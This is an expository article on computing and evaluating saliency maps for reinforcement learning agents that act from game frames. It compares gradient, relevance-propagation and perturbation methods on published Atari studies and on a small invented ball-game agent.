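# Saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents that act from images: how they are computed and how to judge them

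## What a saliency map says about an agent that acts from images

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a score for how much it mattered to a model's output. It is usually shown as a coloured overlay, bright where the scores are high. Researchers first made saliency maps for image classifiers, which are networks that name what a picture shows. They now also make them for reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn how to act by trial and error, often from only the screen of a video game. An agent's map covers a single moment. If the agent moved left, for example, the map marks the parts of the screen at that moment that the move depended on.

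A saliency map displays an attribution, which divides responsibility for one output of the model among its inputs. The choice of output matters because an agent's network can produce several numbers for the same screen, and the maps for two of them may have little in common.

### From pixels to an action

At each time step the agent takes an action, and its environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

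G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight future rewards get. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) used 0.99 for an agent in the shooting game VizDoom and 0.8 for one in a driving simulation. A reward twenty steps away keeps 82 per cent of its weight at 0.99 and about 1 per cent at 0.8.

The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent sees. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. The state value V(s) is its estimate of how good the situation is overall, calculated as the average of the Q-values weighted by the policy's probabilities. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

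*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) set the pattern for agents that work from images. A convolutional network takes in pixels, slides small learned filters across the picture, and outputs an estimate of future rewards. One screenshot cannot show which way a ball is travelling, so the network gets several frames at once. An Atari screen measures 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the 2013 system converted the screen to greyscale, reduced and cropped it to 84 by 84, and took the last four of the resulting frames as input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes the same 84 × 84 × 4 array, or 28,224 numbers per decision. Using four frames is only a convention, and the VizDoom agent of Zuo and colleagues gets five, each 60 by 40.

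A method that scores every input number produces four maps, one for each frame in the stack. To get a single map, researchers can add the four together, show only the newest, or treat each pixel position as one feature across the whole stack. Hiding a ball in only the newest frame is a different test from hiding it in all four, because the network was probably never trained on a ball that vanishes in mid-flight.

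Three kinds of agent come up again and again:

- DQN (deep Q-network) outputs one Q-value per action. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the agent takes the action with the largest, except when it explores with a random move.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) outputs a probability for each action and, separately, a state value. It is the synchronous version of A3C, which, in the description of Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, learns a policy and a value function jointly.
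- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) normally has the same two outputs as A2C, and its training rule limits how far a single update can move the policy.

A2C and PPO networks have separate outputs for the probability of each action and the estimated value of the state. In DQN, the Q-value for an action reflects both how good the state is and how good that action is compared with the others.

### Why a classifier is easier to explain

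Unlike a classifier, which handles each picture on its own, an agent makes a sequence of decisions. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that a decision may depend on delayed rewards which the current frame does not show. For example, Zuo and colleagues show an agent in the submarine game Seaquest that waits at the surface while its oxygen refills. Their map marks the oxygen bar, but it can't mark the reason for waiting, which is that a full tank helps later, on the next dive.

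The sequence also makes it harder to choose which frames to explain. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and Huber and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has no separate test set to draw from. They had to choose frames from gameplay, and they used an algorithm to select their example pictures to avoid showing only flattering ones.

Zuo and colleagues point out that classifiers and agents also differ in their outputs. A well-trained classifier gives the wrong labels probabilities close to zero, whereas an agent often gives several actions similar probabilities. An explanation that groups together all the actions the agent didn't take loses information, because the reader may want to know why the agent went left instead of staying put.

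Q-values combine how good the situation is with how good the action is, which creates a difficulty specific to them. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports that, for a trained Seaquest agent, the average state value was about 15, while the average gap between the best and second-best actions was roughly 0.04. The part of the Q-value that determined the agent's choice was therefore less than a third of one per cent of the total. In a case like this, a saliency map for the chosen action's Q-value will mostly show why the game is going well.

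### An invented agent with small numbers

Suppose an agent plays a simple ball game with three actions: left, stay and right. Its frame has four regions of equal size, which hold the ball, the bricks, the score counter and plain background. Masking a region means replacing its pixels with a reference value, such as black. Each visible region adds a fixed amount to each Q-value.

| | Left | Stay | Right |
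|---|---|---|---|
| All four regions masked | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Ball adds | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bricks add | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Score counter adds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Background adds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole frame | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A softmax, which raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, turns 5, 4 and 3 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The agent goes left. With everything masked it would go right, so the network gives one action a higher probability than the others even when the screen is blank.

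No real network adds up its regions this neatly, but the simplification gives the Q-values an indisputable attribution. The Q-value of going left is 5 on the whole frame and 0 on the masked one. Of that difference, 2 comes from the ball, 3 from the score counter and none from the bricks or the background. By this attribution, the score counter is the most important thing on the screen. But it raises all three Q-values by the same amount, so it doesn't change the agent's preferences among the actions. Masking it lowers the Q-values to 2, 1 and 0 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the agent still goes left.

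Probabilities are harder to divide among features, because a feature's contribution can depend on the order in which the features are revealed. When the frame is fully masked, left has a probability of 0.24. Revealing the bricks raises it to 0.33, and then revealing the ball raises it to 0.67. If the ball is revealed first, the probability rises to 0.67 and the bricks then add nothing. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a feature's contribution over all possible orders. Here it gives the ball 0.38, the bricks 0.04, and the score counter and background zero.

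### Which output to explain

The four quantities measure different things, and only some of them change when the score counter disappears. The state value in the table below is the average of the Q-values weighted by the softmax probabilities.

| Output | Question it answers | Whole frame | Score counter masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of left | Why did the agent go left and not elsewhere? | 0.67 | 0.67 |
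| Q-value of left | Why does the agent expect this much if it goes left? | 5 | 2 |
| State value | Why does the agent rate this moment so highly? | 4.58 | 1.58 |
| Advantage of left | Why is left better than what the agent usually does here? | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Real agents show the same split. Wang and colleagues built a network with one stream of layers for the state value and another for the advantages, and drew a map for each while it played the racing game Enduro. The value map marked the score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The advantage map was almost empty on an open road, where steering hardly matters, but marked the car ahead when a collision was near. These maps show only two moments of one game and prove little about agents in general, but Huber and colleagues later compared five methods on four Atari games and found that four of them regularly highlighted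 the score. The fifth, SARFA, is designed to explain the chosen action, and it did not mark the score in any of the maps they looked at.

A saliency map of the state value should highlight the score counter, because the score is a good indicator of how the game is going. It is a mistake, however, to read that map as an explanation of why the agent chose a move.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates an agent's behaviour (what it does), its outcomes (the return it actually collects) and predictions (estimates of that return), and criticises earlier work for often conflating the three. Its clearest example is a game of noughts and crosses between two perfect players. Every such game ends in a draw, so the correct value estimate is zero in every position. In one position, the agent must block the bottom-centre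 square or lose. An attribution of the value estimate gives every square zero, because no square helps to predict a result that never varies, and anyone who had only this map would conclude that nothing on the board mattered. An attribution of the outcome gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks that force the block.

An input's share in the agent's action and its share in the value estimate can have opposite signs. In the same paper's version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, a clue after the first guess gets a large positive share in the agent's next guess because it narrows down the possible codes. It gets a large negative share in the value estimate because a luckier clue would have narrowed them down further.

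An agent's outcome, the return it will actually collect, differs from every target in the table because it is not an output of the network. To attribute the outcome to features, Beechey and colleagues compute what would happen if the agent acted on partial information in the state being explained and normally everywhere else. This requires a model of the game or many simulated continuations. A feature can also affect behaviour without affecting the outcome. Their example is a road sign at a junction where both turnings lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign influences which way the agent turns but not the length of the journey. Saliency maps are ordinarily computed from the network's outputs on a frame, so they explain behaviour and predictions but not outcomes.

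Most people use a saliency map to ask why the agent chose an action. The natural quantity to map is then the action's probability for an A2C or PPO agent and its advantage for a DQN. A DQN doesn't produce probabilities, and applying a softmax to its Q-values is a convention added from outside. For two actions whose Q-values are 0.04 apart, the typical gap in Seaquest, the softmax gives 51 and 49 per cent, though the agent would take the better action every time outside exploration. The advantage can also mislead. If an agent always takes the best action, its state value equals its highest Q-value, so the advantage of the chosen action is zero whatever is on the screen. Wang and colleagues avoid this in their network by subtracting the plain average over actions instead. For the invented agent that average is 4, which makes the advantage of left 1 rather than 0.42. Subtracting either the state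 value or the average removes the score counter's effect, but the resulting numbers are not comparable, so a paper that reports "advantage" should say which it used.

### The first maps of Atari agents

The techniques came from computer vision. Wang and colleagues made their Enduro maps with a method that Simonyan and co-authors had published for image classifiers in 2013. The oldest method in the comparison by Huber and colleagues slides a patch of solid colour over the picture and comes from a 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus, also on classifiers. Wang's maps were a minor part of a 2016 conference paper about network design. Zahavy and co-authors applied gradient maps to DQN agents the same year.

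Saliency became the main subject with Greydanus, Koul and colleagues' *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). They used maps to study what strong agents attend to, how that changes during learning, and whether agents make decisions for the right reasons. They reported that the maps helped non-experts reason about the agents. In 2018, Iyer and co-authors made maps of whole objects by greying out one object at a time. Today's methods use gradients or relevance propagation, perturb the frame, or train a second network to produce the map.

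Puri, Verma and colleagues soon objected in *Explain Your Move* (2019), the paper that introduced SARFA, that existing perturbation methods often highlighted regions irrelevant to the action the agent took. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described the use of saliency maps on agents as primarily exploratory, meaning that people looked at the maps and formed impressions. Going beyond impressions requires criteria for what makes a map good.

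### Three criteria for a good map

Zuo and colleagues name faithfulness, specificity and robustness.

A map is faithful if the model produces the target output when given the high-scoring features and fails to produce it without them. Huber and colleagues call this fidelity. It matters because a map can look sensible to a person and still have nothing to do with what drives the agent. For the invented agent, a map that marks only the ball does well. When the agent sees only the ball, its Q-values are 2, 0 and 1, so it goes left. If only the ball is masked, all three Q-values are 3, so left no longer has a higher value than the other actions.

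Specificity means that "only critical features receive high attribution"; Zuo and colleagues mention that some papers call it sparseness. Without specificity, faithfulness is too easy to achieve. A map that marks the entire frame is faithful by the definition above, since the agent goes left with every region visible and right with every region masked, but the reader learns nothing from it.

Robustness means that the explanation stays consistent when the input varies slightly. It matters because an agent processes nearly identical frames many times a second, and a map that changes a lot between two such frames doesn't explain either one reliably. This criterion needs more caution than the others. If the agent reacts sharply to a small change, such as a ball moving just out of reach, a faithful map should change too. Robustness also doesn't show that a map is informative, since a map that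 stayed the same for every frame would be perfectly robust.

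## Computing a map from gradients and relevance propagation

Anyone who has the agent's network and its learned weights can trace an output back through the layers to the pixels. In a forward pass, the network takes in a frame and computes its outputs. A backward pass starts at one chosen output and calculates, layer by layer, how much each earlier value affects it. Standard software already includes the backward pass because it is also used to train neural networks. The number of passes is a convenient measure of how much computation a map requires.

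Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tried six gradient-based methods on agents that play Breakout and Seaquest. They trained four types of agent, two from the DQN family and two from the A3C family, and judged the maps by eye. They did not try SmoothGrad, integrated gradients or relevance propagation, so their results don't show how those three compare with the six they tried.

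### The plain gradient

The gradient of an output F with respect to the frame x is the list of its partial derivatives:

M(x) = ∂F(x)/∂x

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. One forward pass and one backward pass give the entries for every pixel of every frame in the stack.

Wang and colleagues made their Enduro maps by taking two gradients of the same frames, one for the state value V and one for the advantage A:

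value map = |∇ₛ V(s)|

advantage map = |∇ₛ A(s, a*)|

Here s is the stack of frames and a* is the action with the highest advantage. Each map needs its own backward pass. For display, they put the greyscale frame in the green and blue channels of an image and the map in the red channel. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) applied the same formula to the value and policy of an agent in a shooting game. Both maps were bright around the monster, which the researchers took as a sign of reasonable learning. But the maps show only that both outputs are sensitive to pixels near the monster.

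Taking the absolute value discards the gradient's sign, which distinguishes pixels that raise the output from pixels that lower it. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest that the sign may often reflect only contrast, with a dark ball on a light background giving a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background giving a positive one. They also recommend capping the scores at about the 99th percentile, because otherwise a few extreme pixels can make the rest of the map almost black.

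For the invented agent, let each region's visibility be a number from 0 (masked) to 1 (fully visible), and let a half-visible region add half its usual amount. These are the gradients on the whole frame:

| Gradient of | Ball | Bricks | Score counter | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value of left | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Q-value of left minus the average Q-value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of left | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

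The top row ranks the score counter above the ball. Subtracting the average Q-value leaves only the ball.

The bricks have a negative gradient for the probability of left, although their Shapley value was +0.04. On the whole frame, stay is the closest alternative to left, and the bricks raise stay's Q-value. On the masked frame, the agent prefers right, and the bricks lower right's Q-value. The gradient describes only small changes to the whole frame, so it reflects the bricks' effect on stay far more than their effect on right.

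Greydanus and colleagues objected that such small changes can lack physical meaning. A ball in a game moves or disappears, but it doesn't become one per cent brighter. Noise is the more visible problem. Rosynski and colleagues got noisy gradient maps from all their agents, with important features mixed in among irrelevant specks, and considered the method very poorly suited to debugging. In Seaquest, the advantage gradient was still somewhat stronger on the player's submarine, and the value gradient on the oxygen bar.

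### SmoothGrad

A map may look speckled because the network relies on scattered pixels, or because, as Smilkov and colleagues proposed, the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. They recorded the derivatives for one pixel as they gradually altered an image by an amount too small for a person to see. The derivatives varied widely, even though the network, an image classifier, classified every version correctly.

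SmoothGrad averages out these fluctuations:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

The user adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the frame and computes the gradient, does this n times with fresh noise each time, and averages the gradients. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with σ at 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. A map made from 50 samples takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

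"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that, in a random sample of 200 photographs, SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. The comparison relied on appearance because there was no correct answer to check against, and a cleaner map isn't necessarily closer to how the network works. SmoothGrad may also work less well on game frames, because the agent has normally trained on frames without the noise that SmoothGrad adds, and that noise could hide a ball only a pixel or two wide.

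### Saturation and integrated gradients

Suppose the ball now has its full effect on left's Q-value as soon as it is half visible. Its contribution rises from 0 to 2 as visibility goes from 0 to 0.5, a rate of 4, and then stays at 2. In the unmasked frame, where the ball is fully visible, its gradient is therefore 0, even though masking it would lower the Q-value by 2. This problem is called saturation. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because noise with σ = 0.2 pushes the visibility below one half in only about 0.6 per cent of samples, so the average gradient is about 0.02.

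Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced to deal with this, collects gradients along the whole way from a reference frame x′ to the real frame x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program fades the real frame in from the reference in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the two frames. With four steps, at visibilities of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the ball's gradients are 4, 4, 0 and 0, so it gets a score of 2. The score counter's gradient is 3 at every step, so it gets a score of 3.

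These scores add up to 5, the Q-value of left on the whole frame minus its Q-value on the masked frame. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Users can check for it, and if the sum is off, the program needs more steps. The researchers put the number of calls to the network at 20 to 300.

In the original agent, without saturation, integrated gradients for the probability of left give the ball 0.37 and the bricks 0.05, close to the Shapley values of 0.38 and 0.04. The bricks' score is positive again because the path includes the dim frames, where the bricks count against right. The two methods can differ far more. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole change to the input that ends at 1, whereas the Shapley value gives each input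 half. They concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

The mathematical case for the method is based on axioms. Many paths lead from the reference frame to the real one, and each gives a different attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same values and the same role in the function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that later work derived the same method from several other sets of axioms, but that each of these proofs fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

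The reference frame is the most important assumption in practice. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for picture classifiers and advise checking that the output there is close to zero. A Q-value need not be zero on a black screen, and the invented agent's Q-value for right is 1 when everything is masked. Any pixel that matches the reference also scores zero, because its score is multiplied by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). In Breakout, a tunnel through the bricks shows the black background, so with a black reference frame it would score zero however much the agent relied on it.

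### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Each filter in that layer produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers that shows where in the picture the filter responded. The method first gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight, which is the average gradient of the output over the map's Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

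L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Finally, the user stretches this grid to the size of the frame. The cost is one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

The resulting map is coarse. With an 84 × 84 frame, the layers that Wang and colleagues list for the usual Atari network produce grids of 20 × 20, 9 × 9 and 7 × 7. A map from the last layer therefore has 49 cells, each 12 pixels wide when the map is stretched to the size of the frame, and a small ball fills only a fraction of a cell.

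Rosynski and colleagues got their best Grad-CAM maps from the first convolutional layer. Maps from higher layers placed features less precisely and were more often inverted, with the important objects dark and their surroundings bright. The first layer combines the whole stack of frames, so in Breakout a single map showed where the ball had come from. In Seaquest, Grad-CAM missed the oxygen bar and the rescued divers.

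They also looked for a link between the map and the action, expecting, for instance, that a fish would stand out if the submarine was fleeing from it. They found none, even though Grad-CAM starts from the output for one particular action. They suspected that averaging over all the feature maps had hidden the difference between features the agent merely recognised and features that decided its move. This is a more serious failure than low resolution for someone who wants to know why the agent went left.

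### Guided backpropagation and the response to edges

Most layers in these networks end in a ReLU. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass so that it also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. It takes the same amount of computation as a plain gradient.

Rosynski and colleagues found that this method gave the best and most stable maps of the six, and they used it to find bugs. One of their agents scored more than 3,000 points in Seaquest, which was about normal for its type, so the problem could not be seen from the score. Its value map, however, was strong but chaotic. They traced this to two programming errors in the value stream: a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the value and advantage streams.

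They also put the guided rule into Grad-CAM. In Seaquest, this modified Grad-CAM gave the clearest maps of any method for an agent saved after 325 episodes of training, although the rewards showed no sign of learning until about episode 1,500. Its maps showed nothing for the fully trained version of the same agent. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, was unstable. When the Grad-CAM map was inverted, the important objects had a score of zero, so the product was also zero there.

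Adebayo and co-authors argued in 2018 that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM work much like edge detectors, because their maps still showed the outlines of objects after the parameter randomisation test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. An edge detector outlines the ball and the paddle even if the agent has learned nothing about them, so its map can look convincing without reflecting what the agent has learned.

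Rosynski and colleagues disputed that this applies to game agents. Their best evidence is a Seaquest agent that had learned to stay at one depth and shoot sideways. Its map strongly marked a fish at that depth and barely marked fish elsewhere, whereas a pure edge detector would have outlined them all. But a map can depend on both edges and what the network has learned, and we can't separate the two by looking at frames.

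### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and co-authors introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers in 2015. It divides the output's value among the neurons of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. It doesn't measure how the output would change if the input changed. In *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huber (2024) identifies conservation as LRP's defining property, meaning that the relevance values R in every layer add up to the output.

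F(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ

The last sum runs over the pixels. Different versions of LRP divide the relevance differently. A basic one, the z⁺-rule, counts only positive contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σₙ (aₙwₙₖ)⁺] Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and the plus sign means that negative numbers become zero. The rule ignores the bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its inputs. Computing an LRP map takes one forward pass and one backward pass, about as much computation as a plain gradient.

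We can treat the invented agent as a single-layer network whose biases are the Q-values on the masked frame. For left, the bias is 0, and the z⁺-rule gives the ball 2 and the score counter 3, as integrated gradients do. For stay, the ball and the bricks each add 1, the score counter adds 3 and the bias is −1. LRP divides the Q-value of 4 among the three objects in proportion to what they add, which gives 0.8, 0.8 and 2.4. Integrated gradients give 1, 1 and 3 because they explain the change in Q-value from −1 to 4. For right, the score counter gets all 3 points of relevance and the bricks get none, although they lower the Q-value by 1, because the z⁺-rule never shows evidence against an action.

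Sundararajan and colleagues raised the deeper objection that LRP can give different maps for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input. Suppose x and y are the brightnesses of two pixels, and one network outputs x. Another computes x + y in one hidden neuron and y in a second, then subtracts the second from the first, so it also outputs x. When x and y are both 1, the z⁺-rule gives x a score of 1 in the first network, but gives x and y 0.5 each in the second. The gradient is 1 for x and 0 for y in both networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad also depends only on the function and not on how the network computes it. With LRP, two agents that behave identically on every possible frame could appear to attend to different things.

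### A selective variant for Atari agents

Huber, Schiller and André proposed a version of LRP for game agents in 2019, because z⁺-rule maps often mark too much of the screen. Their method has three stages:

1. In the fully connected layers, which come last in the network, it uses the z⁺-rule.
2. Between convolutional layers, each neuron passes all its relevance to the one input neuron that contributed most to it. Mathematicians call picking the largest item "argmax", so the method is known as LRP-argmax.
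3. From the first convolutional layer to the pixels, it returns to the z⁺-rule, because argmax there would leave only a few isolated dots.

The total relevance stays the same and the cost is still one forward pass and one backward sweep.

In Huber's example from Enduro, the z⁺-rule marked the cars and the edge of the road, while LRP-argmax marked only the cars just ahead. In Space Invaders, the LRP-argmax map left out the shields and kept the outer aliens, which are the ones the agent can hit. Deleting low scores can produce a similar map, but the right cut-off varies between games. Keeping the 42 highest scores worked for Space Invaders, but in Pacman it removed the player's position.

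A selective map is designed to leave out parts of the image, and those parts may matter. For example, if the argmax rule divided the invented agent's Q-value for the action "left" among the image regions, the score counter would get all 5 points and the ball would get none.

LRP also needs an extra rule for networks like Wang's, which add a state value and an advantage. Huber and co-authors divide the Q-value in proportion to the two parts, measuring the advantage against the average over actions and counting only positive amounts. If the invented agent had such a network, with a state value of 4, the 5 points for left would split into 4 for the value stream and 1 for the advantage stream. For right, which is worse than average, the value stream would get everything, so the map would contain no information specific to right. In a game like Seaquest, where the gap between actions is tiny compared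 with the state value, the value stream will probably get nearly all the relevance. Huber and co-authors colour the value stream's share red and the advantage stream's share green, so the green share is the more useful one for understanding the choice of action.

Even then, the map may depend little on the action it is meant to explain. When Huber replaced the learned weights of a Pacman agent with random ones, layer by layer, the maps changed, but they did not reflect the fully connected layers enough. Those layers turn what the agent has detected into a separate number for each action, so LRP-argmax maps for two different actions can look much the same. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* still used LRP as its main method in 2025, because the maps are sharp and take little computation, but repeated its key results with plain gradients, SmoothGrad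 and perturbation.

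## Computing a map by perturbing the frame

Gradients and relevance propagation need the network's weights. A perturbation method needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it works on any agent that someone can run. Puri and colleagues used one to explain moves by the chess engine Stockfish, using only the value the engine gave to each move.

The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Alter one part of the frame, for example by blacking it out.
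2. Run the agent on the altered frame.
3. Score that part by how much the output changed, and go on to the next part.

Each altered frame requires one forward pass and no backward pass. A map can take from a handful of passes to several thousand, depending on how many alterations the method makes. Some methods alter many parts of the frame at once, then calculate how much each part mattered.

### Occlusion

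The method of Zeiler and Fergus slides a square patch of solid colour across the frame. Huber and colleagues write the score of the pixels under the patch as

S = 1 − q(I′)

Here I′ is the altered frame, and q(I′) is the Q-value, in that frame, of the action the agent takes on the unaltered frame I. The 1 makes sense for a classifier, whose output can't exceed 1, but has no meaning for a Q-value. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the map once a program rescales it for display, so the formula produces the same map as the drop q(I) − q(I′).

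For the invented agent, occlusion gives the ball 2, the bricks 0, the score counter 3 and the background 0, which match the plain gradient's values. Unlike the gradient, occlusion still gives the ball 2 in the saturated version of the agent.

The user chooses the colour of the patch, its size and how far it moves at each step. A small patch may cover only part of an object, and a large one may cover several objects. Covering an 84 × 84 frame with patches laid side by side takes 441 passes if the patches are 4 × 4 pixels and 49 if they are 12 × 12.

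### A local blur, with separate maps for actor and critic

Greydanus and colleagues objected that a solid patch adds information as well as removing it. A grey square has a colour and edges of its own, and might make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. They blurred a small area instead. For a position (i, j), the altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

A is a copy of the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. M is a spot centred on (i, j), close to 1 in the middle and fading towards 0, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels (a variance of 25). The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result is blurred in the middle of the spot and sharp far from it. Greydanus and colleagues describe this as adding uncertainty about position, since a blurred ball in Pong could be in any of several places.

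Their agents were of the A3C type. The part that outputs the policy is called the actor and the part that outputs the state value the critic, and each gets its own score:

actor score = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

critic score = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

In the actor's formula, π is the list of logits, the inputs to the softmax, and the squared double bars mean that the change in each logit is squared and the squares are added up. One forward pass produces both scores. Greydanus and colleagues moved the spot five pixels at a time, so each 80 × 80 frame required 256 altered frames instead of 6,400. They then enlarged the result to full size.

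The actor's and critic's maps can highlight the same object at different times. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien as the agent began to aim at it, and the critic's map highlighted it later, when the agent fired and a reward was close.

For the invented agent, we can use the Q-values as logits. Masking the ball lowers them by 2, 1 and 0, so the actor score is ½(4 + 1 + 0) = 2.5. Masking the bricks changes them by 0, 1 and −1, which gives ½(0 + 1 + 1) = 1. Masking the score counter lowers all three by 3, which gives ½(9 + 9 + 9) = 13.5. The background has an actor score of 0.

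The score counter gets the largest saliency score, even though it has no effect on the policy. If the formula used probabilities instead of logits, the saliency scores would be 0.09, 0.02, 0 and 0. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because they gave sharper maps. That choice is less risky for an A3C agent than for a DQN, whose Q-values include the state value.

### Object saliency

Blurred spots and square patches ignore where objects begin and end. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, removed whole objects instead. Their program finds objects by template matching. It slides a small stored picture of each object, such as a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, over the frame and looks for places where the two agree. It then paints one object at a time in the background colour and computes

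w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

where s is the original frame, sₒ is the frame without the object, and a is the chosen action. Iyer and colleagues put the cost at 2k forward passes for k objects. In fact k + 1 are enough, because the unaltered frame needs only one pass.

Object saliency maps use the occlusion formula with object-shaped patches. The user has to supply a template for every kind of object, and the maps can't mark anything that has no template, such as a gap between two walls.

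The sign of w doesn't show whether an object led the agent to choose an action. Iyer and colleagues call an object good if w is positive, because it raises the expected reward, and bad if w is negative. But suppose a ghost lowers the Q-value of going left by 1 and that of every other action by 5. The ghost may be the only reason the agent goes left, yet its w is negative. A "good" object may also have nothing to do with the choice of action. For example, the score counter has the highest w of any object on the invented agent's screen, at 3.

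### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, alters many parts of the frame at once and then fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier, whether it works on text, tables or images. For an image it goes as follows:

1. A segmentation program divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
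2. LIME makes N altered images. In each one it greys out a random selection of superpixels, and the number it greys out is random too.
3. It runs the model on all of them and records the outputs.
4. It fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible.

The fit minimises

Σ exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) · (f(z) − w · z′)²

over the altered images z. The output of the model is f(z), and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which superpixels are visible. D(x, z) is the distance between the original image x and the altered one, so images close to the original count for more, and σ sets how quickly that weight falls off. The fitted weights w are the scores. To keep the explanation short, LIME first uses a statistical procedure called the lasso to choose K superpixels and then fits weights for those alone. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for their pictures.

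The invented agent's Q-value for left is already a weighted sum, so LIME recovers 2, 0, 3 and 0 for any value of σ. With K = 1, LIME would keep only the score counter.

Unlike the other methods, fitting a weighted sum lets the user measure how well it predicts the model's outputs on the altered images. A large error shows that the map oversimplifies the model. Any map made of patches will still miss some properties. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no single superpixel can explain.

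Segmentation is a problem for game frames. A ball of a few pixels may end up in the same superpixel as the wall behind it, and every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score. Huber and colleagues describe LIME as very dependent on the segmentation algorithm, and they used three different ones. Computation time is less of a problem than it was. In 2016, one explanation of a large image classifier took about ten minutes, but Huber and colleagues were able to limit each map to three seconds for their much smaller Atari networks.

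### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, also use random combinations, but do without superpixels and without fitting a model. RISE, which stands for randomized input sampling for explanation, multiplies the frame by a random mask with values between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves a pixel as it is, and a value of 0 turns it black. The score of pixel λ is the average output over N masks, with each output weighted by how visible the pixel was:

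S(λ) = (1 / pN) · Σᵢ q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

RISE makes each mask from a small grid of ones and zeros, in which each cell is a one with probability p. It enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the frame, then cuts out a frame-sized piece at a random offset. Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for not switching each pixel on or off independently. Scattered changes to single pixels can cause large, misleading changes in the output, and a frame has so many possible masks that a sample of them would give little information. The user chooses N, p and the size of the grid. A 7 × 7 grid on an 84 × 84 frame gives cells 12 pixels wide.

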